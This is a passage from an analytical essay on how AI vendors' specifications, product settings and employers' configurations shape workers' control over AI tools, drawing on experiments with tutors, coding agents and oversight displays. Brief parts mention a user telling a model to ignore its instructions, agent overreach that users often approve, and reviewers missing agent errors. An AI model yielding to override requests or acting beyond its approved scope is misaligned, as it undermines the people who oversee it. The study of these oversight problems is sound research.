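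| Guideline | OpenAI, as its weakest defaults | Instructions from the operator or user, even implied ones |

For instance, the operator of a maths tutor might tell the model to give hints and never a full solution. If a pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. The operator's authority also covers requests that its instructions don't mention. In another of OpenAI's examples, the operator of a recipe app tells the model to provide recipes and cooking advice but doesn't mention other subjects. The model should still decline a question about sports news, because answering would go against the spirit of the instructions.

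OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

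Anthropic trains its Claude models with a similar document, *Claude's constitution*, which it published in January 2026. The document names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, operators, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but users have some protections that operators cannot remove.

Both companies warn that training does not always produce the behaviour they describe, so a rule that depends on training is weaker than a limit in the surrounding software. A coding agent with no access to its employer's live website cannot publish code there, while one that has access and is only instructed not to publish will probably obey but might not. A union that wanted to leave some decision to people would do better to ask for the software limit.

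### When the employer is the operator and the worker is the user

An insurance company might build an assistant for its claims handlers and instruct the model to take claims in the order they arrive, propose a settlement for each, and decline requests to skip a step. A handler can ask to take an urgent case first, but the model should follow the company's instructions. The model's vendor designed it to rank the company's instructions above the handler's, but the company chose those instructions when it deployed the assistant.

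Managers could give the same orders before language models, but a claims handler could often break an office rule for an urgent case and explain later, much as Noble's machinists turned down the feed. An assistant that applies the rule to every claim makes this harder, unless the handler can work without the assistant.

OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what the operator has told the model, and that users and operators may have different goals. So when the assistant refuses a request, the claims handler may not be able to tell whether the insurer or the vendor is responsible. But the handler's union could bargain directly only with the insurer.

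OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for shoppers, who can leave a store whose chatbot annoys them, but much weaker for employees, who would have to change jobs. Restrictive instructions might eventually make it harder for the insurer to recruit, but that is a slow and uncertain check on how the insurer configures its assistant.

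OpenAI also makes three commitments for ChatGPT and the other products it sells directly to consumers: people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, they should be able to know the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and customisation should never override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these principles too. It points out that anyone can still use the consumer products. A claims handler can use them at home, but not to process the company's claims. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the section containing these commitments unchanged.

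Anthropic's list of protections is more useful to an employee, because it applies regardless of the operator's instructions. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. It should not help with clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and illegal discrimination. It should ignore instructions to demean users in ways they would not want.

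These protections would matter to a worker whose employer wanted to use an assistant for deception or abuse. They do not cover the pace of work, the order of tasks, staffing, or the right to reject the assistant's proposal. The ban on helping with illegal data collection protects staff only as far as the law does, and in many places an employer may lawfully monitor much of what people do on its computers. An operator could therefore respect all these protections and still leave the claims handler with almost no discretion.

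An employer's authority over a model can depend on how it bought access, because the employer is not always the operator. If the insurer buys its assistant from a software company, that company writes the instructions, and the insurer can change only what the product lets customers change. In ChatGPT, OpenAI itself sometimes acts as the developer.

Some workers have no place in the order, such as a programmer who reviews changes that product managers have requested from a coding agent. If the programmer rejects a change and asks for a different method in a code-review comment, the agent may read that comment through a software tool. Under the Model Spec, material that arrives through a tool has no authority by default, so the agent should treat the comment as information unless someone with authority has indicated otherwise.

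OpenAI expects coding assistants to follow guidance files and relevant comments in the code, since a user who asks for a feature would normally want that. A company could likewise instruct its agent to obey programmers' review comments. But the programmers would have this authority because the company granted it, and the company could take it back by editing a line of text.

### Approval steps, administrator settings and logs

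An agent that asked for permission at every step would be of little use. OpenAI therefore requires a "scope of autonomy" that both the model and the user understand. It covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. The vendor can build the scope into the product, or the agent can propose one for a particular task. Before booking a business trip, for example, the agent might list the flights, hotel and budget and ask the user to confirm them.

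OpenAI uses the example of a coding assistant to show how a product can set an AI's scope. The assistant has an option to apply changes automatically. If a programmer asks it to fix a memory fault with the option on, the new code appears directly in the file instead of being shown first as a proposal. This setting means the programmer inspects changes after they are made rather than approving each one beforehand, even though the model is the same.

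More approval steps do not always give a person more control. OpenAI warns that a very narrow scope, with repeated confirmations for trivial actions, could lead users to confirm everything automatically. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a similar danger when the agent is usually right. Once everyone has agreed on a scope, only the original user or the developer may widen it. A programmer who only reviews an agent's overnight work could not authorize it to do more, even to correct an obvious omission.

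Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot are examples of these choices in products that companies buy. Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, it asked for permission before editing a file or running most commands. A programmer could let it edit without asking, or turn off the permission prompts entirely. But an employer could install settings that overrode the programmer's own, and use them to block particular commands or prevent the programmer from turning off the prompts.

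Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts documents and summarises messages inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The employee asks for a draft and decides whether to keep it. The employer decides who has a licence and which company files each employee can open. Those permissions also limit what Copilot can find for that employee.

| Who can change it | Claude Code | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | Which permission settings exist; which events the product can record | Which programs include Copilot; which events the product can record |
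| Employer | Blocked commands; whether programmers may turn off permission prompts; whether to collect usage records | Licences; access to company files; whether usage reports show names |
| Worker | Requests; approval of edits; permission prompts, within the employer's limits | Requests; whether to keep, change or discard a draft |

Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot could also record how people used them. In 2025, Claude Code could send an employer's monitoring system figures on sessions, costs and lines of code, and on whether the programmer accepted or rejected proposed edits. It left out the text of requests unless someone turned that on. Microsoft kept an audit log of employees' use of Copilot, and authorised staff could search the stored requests and answers. Its usage reports for administrators hid employees' names by default, but an administrator could choose to show them, and an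 employee could not reverse that choice.

These records resemble the keystroke counts of the 1980s, which many managers never used. A count of accepted and rejected edits could help a company judge whether a tool is any good. A manager could also use it to pressure a programmer who rejects more of the agent's work than colleagues do. The vendor makes both uses possible by recording each choice, and its default settings may determine what happens in companies where nobody changes them.

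The vendor also decides how much of the agent's reasoning a reviewer can see. Some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden text before they answer, and users and operators can read it only in summary, if at all. OpenAI says it hides the text because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules, and for competitive reasons. A programmer may still be able to judge the code by reading and testing it, but an employer cannot change a setting to show its reviewers the full reasoning.

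### Recording staff to train agents

Usage records show how an employee worked with an AI tool. An employer could also record the employee's screen, mouse movements and keystrokes to train an agent to do the same work. A company's existing finished documents do not show how people made them, but a recording might show that a claims handler opened an old file before deciding, and abandoned one search and tried another.

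This has the same attraction as record-playback, and it resembles the first step of Taylor's method. But record-playback needed a skilled machinist for each new part, whereas developers train an agent on many recordings so that it can handle cases nobody recorded. If this works, the employer has much less reason to go back to the claims handler, except when the rules or the software change.

The knowledge can also reach more employers. A machine shop's tape was useful to shops that made the same part on a similar machine. If an employer lets a vendor train a general model on its recordings, the vendor can sell that model to any employer, including one that has never hired a claims handler.

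How much workers lose depends on employer decisions that the recording software doesn't determine. The employer could ask for volunteers, pay them for the recordings, or promise not to use the material to assess anyone. Afterwards, it could put the recorded workers in charge of the agent or dismiss them.

### What an employer can get a model to recommend

An organisation's instructions to an AI model work only within the limits of the vendor's training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements describes three levels of control. The vendor shapes the model's values through training, the organisation writes prompts and arranges the workflow, and users ask questions and judge the answers. The organisation and its users can influence what the model recommends, but they cannot undo its training if they reach the model only through the vendor.

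Park represents the vendor's limit as a budget for how far a prompt can move the model's answers from their usual pattern, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a model normally picks an option with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, lowering that probability to one half takes a budget of ½ ln[1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))]. The budget is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. The more firmly a model favours one answer, the larger the budget an employer needs to get the other.

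To see how tight these limits are, Park wrote 20 business scenarios about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, personal autonomy and the welfare of third parties. Each offered a choice between an option that matched vendors' published values, here called the protective option, and one that served a business aim such as profit or speed. In one scenario, machines are due for maintenance but still comply with the rules, and the company can defer the inspection or carry it out now and miss production targets.

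Each model had to act as a business adviser and answer with a single letter. Park presented each scenario in neutral form and then with one of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profit, a looming bankruptcy, or competitors who had already taken the less protective option. Park collected 50 answers for each scenario and condition, or 4,000 per model, and counted a reversal when a model chose the protective option at least half the time in the neutral version but less than half the time under pressure.

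Two of the four models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, one before and one after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and observe certain values. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The average shares in the table cover only scenarios where a reversal was possible.

| Model | Scenarios where a reversal was possible | Average share choosing the protective option, neutral | The same, under pressure | Reversals |
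|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama, after training | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The Llama comparison is the closest here to a clean test of design, because the two versions have the same architecture and received the same prompts. Training gave the model a clear preference for the protective option and made reversals much rarer. But the reversal rates exaggerate how much less responsive it became. Pressure shifted the untrained version's answers by 15 percentage points on average and the trained version's by 10. The untrained version started so close to an even split that slight pressure, or chance, could reverse its majority answer. In a scenario about a promotion shortlist, a fall from 26 answers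 out of 50 to 24 counted as a reversal.

GPT-5 mini's results also show that a model with a strong preference in neutral scenarios can still change its choices under pressure. It chose the protective option every time in all 20 neutral scenarios, but pressure reversed its choice in a quarter of the cases. In one scenario, a company was deciding whether to make an inessential form field compulsory. The model's support for leaving the field optional fell from 100% to zero when the prompt mentioned competitors. An employer would have to test a model under pressure to learn how far its choices can be shifted.

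Two of the scenarios concern work directly. In one, a company has long-term contractors who do core work without benefits, and it can either keep them as contractors or hire those who qualify as employees. Without pressure, both commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, always favoured hiring them. When the prompt mentioned imminent bankruptcy, both always favoured keeping them as contractors, which was Claude Haiku's only reversal in the experiment. In the other, the maintenance scenario, neither model reversed. Claude Haiku always favoured the full inspection, and GPT-5 mini never favoured it in less than 76% of answers. A manager who wanted the tool to support deferring the inspection would usually not have got that support.

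Park also asked the two versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, with 50 rankings for each. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%, and employees also moved up. The model still weighted the five almost as unequally as before, so training changed whose interests it favoured without making it neutral.

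These are small models, and the first Llama version was not trained to follow instructions, so its answers are a poor guide to any product an employer would buy. The prompts also applied pressure without telling the model what to do. An operator could write that company policy is to defer maintenance whenever the machines comply with the rules, and a model trained to obey operators might then recommend deferral. Park kept the prompts simple to find each model's ordinary behaviour, so the experiment does not show how far an employer could shift a model's recommendations with careful instructions.

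Park measured recommendations, not anyone's role. A manager can overrule an unwelcome recommendation, while a technician may have to follow the manager's decision. The results support the narrower claim that the way a vendor trains its AI can limit an employer as well as a worker. In the maintenance case, that limit happens to favour the people who work near the machines.

### When a tool changes after the employer has bought it

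An AI vendor can change the model behind a product while the employer's contract, staffing and written instructions stay the same, whereas a machinist's lathe stayed much the same until someone in the shop altered it. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists dated changes to the interface that businesses use to reach its models, and links to a page of features due for retirement. When a vendor retires a model, employers that relied on it have to switch to another on the vendor's timetable. Park advises organisations to treat the choice of a vendor and each new version of a model as governance decisions, and to repeat their tests after an update.

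Updates can also change who has authority over a feature. The October 2025 Model Spec had a root-level rule, which no operator could override, that a model should limit side effects such as deleting files or sending emails. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision moved this rule to the user level, where operators and users can explicitly override it. On paper, employers can now change a rule that only the vendor could change before. The practical difference may be slight. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged the change to have no functional effect, given what users could already do.

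An employer's settings can limit workers in the same way as a product's design. If an employer locks the setting that lets programmers edit an agent's plan, the programmers are as limited as if the vendor had never built that feature. Someone who studied only the programmers' jobs could not tell which had happened, but the employer could reverse only its own decision to lock the setting.

Vendors do not always control how a model is trained. Park's analysis leaves out organisations that run a model on their own computers and control its training. An employer can take an open-weight model, whose developer has released its trained parameters, and train it further on recordings of its own staff. That employer has then partly designed the tool it deploys.

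## Experiments that change the tool and keep the task

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning tools at random. Suppose a company randomly assigns a hundred programmers to two versions of a coding agent, only one of which lets them edit a proposed change. If everyone's tasks, targets and managers stay the same, the two groups should differ on average only in the version they use. Any difference in their roles beyond what chance would explain is then an effect of the design.

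Few trials of AI compare different versions of a tool on the same task. Most give some people an AI tool and others none. That comparison can show that AI changes what people can do, but not which feature of the tool was responsible or whether another version would have had a different effect.

### What an access trial can show

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports a trial of AI access with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. According to the trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), the apprentices drew lots during school hours. Some got a paid ChatGPT account and the others worked without the internet. All the apprentices first did one task without AI. Each then tried one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

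ChatGPT raised scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points, and on the curriculum task by as much as 44, roughly doubling scores. Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank.

The apprentices could therefore do work with ChatGPT that their training had not covered. The trial doesn't show whether they would get to do it in a job, where an employer could give them an engineer's tasks or keep their jobs as they were and expect more output. The trial also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's design from the effects of everything else that came with it. The control group had no search engine, so any source of information might have produced some of the gain. Brosch and colleagues chose this comparison because apprentices take their examinations without the internet. It is a good way to measure AI's effect on formally assessed competence,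 but the result is a poor guide to an office where everyone can already search the web.

The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median, and did not vary systematically with earlier education. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar pattern in another access trial, where people's gains depended on their skill in working with AI and not on their grades or prior knowledge.

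### Two tutors built on the same model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest comparisons of two designs. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a chatbot built to give hints, or only their books and notes. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4. The pupils then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

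An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the headline percentages. Pupils who practised without AI averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 in the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points, or 48%, and the hint-giving one raised them by 36 points, or 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored about 5 points, or 17%, lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving chatbot scored almost the same as those who had practised without AI. The choice between the two chatbots therefore made a difference of about 5 points when pupils later worked alone.

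Pupils in the plain chatbot group did not think they had learned less. If workers are equally unaware of such a loss, they are unlikely to ask their employer or union for a tool that prevents it.

The hint-giving chatbot also had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, whereas the plain one answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors might have taught pupils the wrong method, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems resembling those the chatbot tended to get wrong. The errors sharply reduced practice scores but had little clear effect on exam scores. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main problem was pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. A third chatbot that had the solutions but could reveal them would have tested this more directly.

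The two chatbots had the same model and chat window but different hidden instructions, of the kind an operator writes. An employer could therefore produce the same effect when deploying a general assistant by adding such instructions.

### Suggesting, commenting and acting

Other experiments vary how much of the task the AI does. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students work on programming tasks with two tools in random order: GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. With the agent, the students' work was 35% more correct on average and took about half as much of their own time, but they had trouble understanding what the agent had done.

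The students already used Copilot regularly and had never used an agent, which should have favoured Copilot. However, three of the four authors are affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The two products also differ in many ways besides autonomy, including the models they use, so the result applies to these products and only loosely to copilots and agents in general.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to an agent or a chatbot, both using GPT-4.1. The agent proposed edits to the student's own files. The chatbot couldn't see those files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups had 50 minutes to build a web game based on noughts and crosses. To measure understanding directly, the researchers then asked the students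 twelve questions about their code, showing them only short excerpts from it. Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but understood it much less. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Among the students with the agent, prior knowledge of web programming still predicted how well they understood the first game but made no detectable difference to its quality, so a manager could not have told novices from experts by looking only at the finished code.

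Students who used the agent did slightly better when they extended the game, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first game, these students did worse than the others. This adjustment is less reliable than the main comparison because the tool had affected the quality of the first game, so students in the two groups whose games were equally good may have differed in ability. The students still preferred agents, which they found quick and easy to use.

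When a programmer whose job is to approve an agent's code understands it less, they also lose some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The experiment is good evidence that design can cause this loss, although the chatbot was deliberately limited and few employers would buy one like it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between a player and an AI in a trading game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The AI was always the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, it proposed a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented after the player had drafted a move. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Each group played one game with each version, in random order, and players could choose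 to play any turn without the AI.

When the researchers asked players which version they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none. But only groups with the delegate seemed to earn more than groups without AI, which achieved 54% of the maximum possible gain. Groups with the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more than that, those with the coach 2.6 and those with the adviser 0.6. Zhu and colleagues think that players with an adviser or coach spoiled good proposals by changing or ignoring them.

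The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three versions, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to them. The time limit also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the model took more than ten to reply, so they had little time to consider its suggestions, as people do when they have a high daily quota of reviews. With more time, players might have made better use of the advice, and the gap between the designs might have narrowed.

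The players' preference for the adviser is easier to interpret. Most of them did not want to give up the decision, and they could keep it by not using the AI. In each version, between 28% and 38% of players never used it for a proposal. An employee whose company has chosen the delegate may not be able to opt out.

### Feeling in control and catching mistakes

People can lose the sense that their work is their own without feeling less in control of it. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, gave 800 people fifteen minutes to prepare for a simulated negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. One group had only the case documents and a notepad, and a second also had a chatbot. A third had a chatbot and a finished AI analysis, organized under headings that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with the same headings but no text under them. The AI filled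 in the sections from its conversation with the user, who could apply or reject later changes.

AI improved the preparation a little, and the headings improved it a little more. But people with AI felt 0.42 standard deviations less ownership of the result than people without it, and those with the headings felt a further 0.23 less ownership than those with a plain chatbot. Ratings of control hardly differed. All four groups averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale that covered whether they had directed the process and could ignore suggestions.

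The ratings of control make sense, because everybody could ignore the AI, but such ratings may reveal little about a tool's influence. The headings led people to identify more of the main conflicts between the two sides, though not more of the risks in the deals they proposed. Whoever chose the headings had some influence over what people thought about, and people did not report feeling constrained by it.

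One reason for caution is that the analysis included fewer than half of the 1,712 people who started the experiment. Completion ranged from 45% to 55% across the four groups, so those who stayed may have differed in unmeasured ways.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *GazeCopilot* (2025), programmers tried three versions of a coding assistant, some of which wrote prompts automatically based on where the programmer was looking. The study detected no difference in how much control or ownership they felt. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used both an ordinary agent and one whose steps they could inspect and change as it worked. With the second agent, they reported a sense of co-ownership and caught errors they would have missed in a review at the end. Letting people change an agent's decisions as it works may affect their sense of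 their role more than changing how they make requests, but neither study is large enough to settle this.

Approval steps matter mainly for the actions they prevent. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules for an agent in advance blocked less of its overreach than people it asked each time, by 25 percentage points. Yet the people it asked approved 40% of the overreaching actions it put to them.

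Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when an agent listed its steps at length. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and became more confident, but they were no more accurate. An employer that measured only the speed of review would count this as a success and might then expect more reviews.

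### One assistant, six ways of using it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), people who used the same AI tool for the same task learned very different amounts, so design alone did not determine what they learned. The experiment was first set up to compare programmers with and without AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution, and the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

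The programmers who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and grouped these programmers by how they had worked.

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
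| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have done well on the quiz anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such research, therefore classifies these patterns of use as observed rather than randomised. The same caution applies to Balepur and colleagues' finding that students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically understood less of their code.

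Even so, design alone can't easily explain a spread from 24% to 86%. Deployment doesn't explain it either, since everyone in the table had the same instructions and pay. The assistant's design let the programmers choose how to use it, and they used it differently. A version restricted to hints, like the one in the Turkish school, would have ruled out the first way of working in the table. An employer could also have narrowed the range, for instance by requiring programmers to explain any code they submitted or by setting a deadline that left no time for questions.

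Brosch and colleagues' apprentices, by contrast, understood their tasks at least as well with ChatGPT as without it, though they answered only four questions immediately after each task. The results may also differ because of the comparison groups. Shen and Tamkin's comparison group could search the web and learned by running into errors and fixing them, while the apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet and often submitted no answer. Another weakness of access trials is that their results depend on what people use instead of AI, which is hard to keep constant. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A design trial avoids some of these problems because everyone gets a tool.

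### Participants without an employer

Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee of $150, told them to finish as fast as they could, and observed them for about an hour. They acknowledge that the participants had less reason to learn Trio than people who needed it for a job. Most people in these experiments had no manager, quota or colleague waiting for their work, and no job to lose by rejecting an AI's suggestion. The experiments can therefore show how design affects understanding, decisions and feelings, which are parts of a role, but not how it affects who gives orders to whom. A design that hardly matters to a participant could matter a great deal to an employee whose manager reads the log of rejected suggestions.

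*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied both whether people saw AI advice and whether money depended on their answers. In one of the experiments, people with no advice and no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time. With advice, they declined 1% of the time, or 7% when money was also at stake. Money also made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. So incentives, which an employer controls, changed how people treated the AI but did not restore their willingness to admit that they didn't know.

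*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with employees of three German manufacturing firms. It used a simulated algorithmic management system, which is software that does part of a manager's job, such as allocating tasks or monitoring performance. The experiment changed the simulation in ways that affected both productivity, which mattered to the firms, and job quality, which mattered to the workers. It included consultations that brought together workers, managers and representatives of the works councils, the elected bodies that give German employees a legal say in some decisions.

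The participants agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and give workers better jobs. This is evidence that people at a workplace can bargain over a tool's design as well as its use. It is weaker evidence that the system would have delivered both benefits, because the people who negotiated the design also judged it, and they judged only a simulation. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

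The German setting probably helped, since managers there are used to consulting a works council and may have to. The simulation helped too, because the researchers could change it to suit the discussion, while a firm may not be able to change a product it has bought.

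## Copilots and agents observed at work

Researchers who study AI in real workplaces can observe people who have managers, colleagues and deadlines, but they can't choose who gets which tool. They rely mainly on usage records and interviews. Usage records, which the tools create automatically, cover thousands of people but rarely record who set a task or who will judge the result. Interviewees can explain both, but there are usually few of them, and they report their own impressions.

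### Autocompletion and agents in programmers' records

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how programmers used agents and autocompletion, an early kind of coding copilot, in the code editor Cursor. As Caosun and Aral (2026) note in *The Augmentation Trap*, Sarkar (2026) found that experienced programmers accepted agents' work more often than less experienced ones did, but accepted less autocompletion. According to a summary on the website Plushcap, the acceptance rate for agents' code was 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience.

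Planning may explain part of this pattern, because someone using an agent has to describe the work before it starts. RDEL's newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives some of Sarkar's figures. With each additional standard deviation of experience, programmers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. Programmers who planned first also accepted more of the results. But these differences are small, and most programmers did not start with a plan. According to the trade publication LeadDev, nearly two-thirds of first messages asked the agent to write code.

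Acceptance is also a poor measure of control. One programmer may accept an agent's work because it matches a detailed request, and another because there is no time to read it. The usage record is the same in both cases, although only the first programmer has kept most of the decision. Sarkar's figures on planning suggest that experienced programmers more often accept work for the first reason. They may also get different tasks, such as changes to code they already know well, where an agent's mistakes are easy to spot.

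Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much more code programmers produced with each kind of tool. They combined records of tool use with the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocompletion raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding an agent that edits code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding one that works on a task unattended brought it to 180%. These figures are cumulative, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

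Much of this gain disappeared between writing code and releasing software, where people still review the changes. A team whose commits rose by 180% would have 2.8 times as many to check. If the employer added no reviewers, the existing ones could be overloaded in the way that, in Aghion and Tirole's model, shifts real authority to whoever proposes the changes. Developers did not receive these tools at random, and the later tools also ran on better models, so the differences between the three figures don't measure the effect of autonomy alone.

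### Programmers who take on unfamiliar languages

Agents may also widen the range of work a programmer does. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and identified the programming language of 57 million changed files. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The number of languages new to the developer rose by 1.2, about four times the usual monthly figure.

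An average below one means developers wrote no code in some months, so part of the jump came from people becoming more active. Quispe and Xu found that the lasting part of the increase came from developers doing more work in more languages. About two-thirds of the rise remained when they excluded every commit that named Claude, although programmers could have used AI for some of the others too.

Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations. A developer who decides to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because Rust is unfamiliar, in which case the project would be the reason for both the new language and the new tool. Developers who had worked in few languages started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who already knew many, which is harder to explain by a general burst of activity. Ide and Talamàs predict that autonomous AI will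 mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, but Quispe and Xu think the benefit also depends on how much remains unfamiliar to a person who can specify and check the work.

The paper does not claim that these developers learned to write Rust unaided. Their roles grew to include Rust projects, but their own ability in the language may have stayed much the same. Many people on GitHub choose their own projects, but a company could use the same tool either to let its programmers move between projects or to assign them work in any language and expect them to manage.

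### Who decides what in a session with an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring control. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

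In Braverman's terms, users kept much of the conception and handed over most of the execution. But the classifier divides decisions only between Claude and the person typing. If a product manager tells a programmer which feature to build and how, and the programmer types those instructions into Claude Code, the classifier may count the manager's decisions as the programmer's. The 70% therefore measures the users' share relative to Claude, and a programmer's share relative to the employer could be much smaller.

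Claude took an average of about eight actions per message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when it made over 80% of the planning decisions. Messages from users the classifier rated as novices at a task led to about five actions each, and messages from experts led to about twelve. By Anthropic's strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise.

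Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how they were measured. The classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. It rated success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, but that does not remove this problem.

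In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time by the strict measure, compared with 29% for everyone else. People in management occupations did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. Judging by these figures, the tool would probably not prevent an employer from letting product managers write the requests to a coding agent, as in the overnight queue example.

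Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a conversation, although it makes up a substantial share of activity. An agent that works through a queue overnight would often count as non-interactive, so the figures omit some of the uses in which people are likely to make the fewest decisions.

### Why people delegate more through some products

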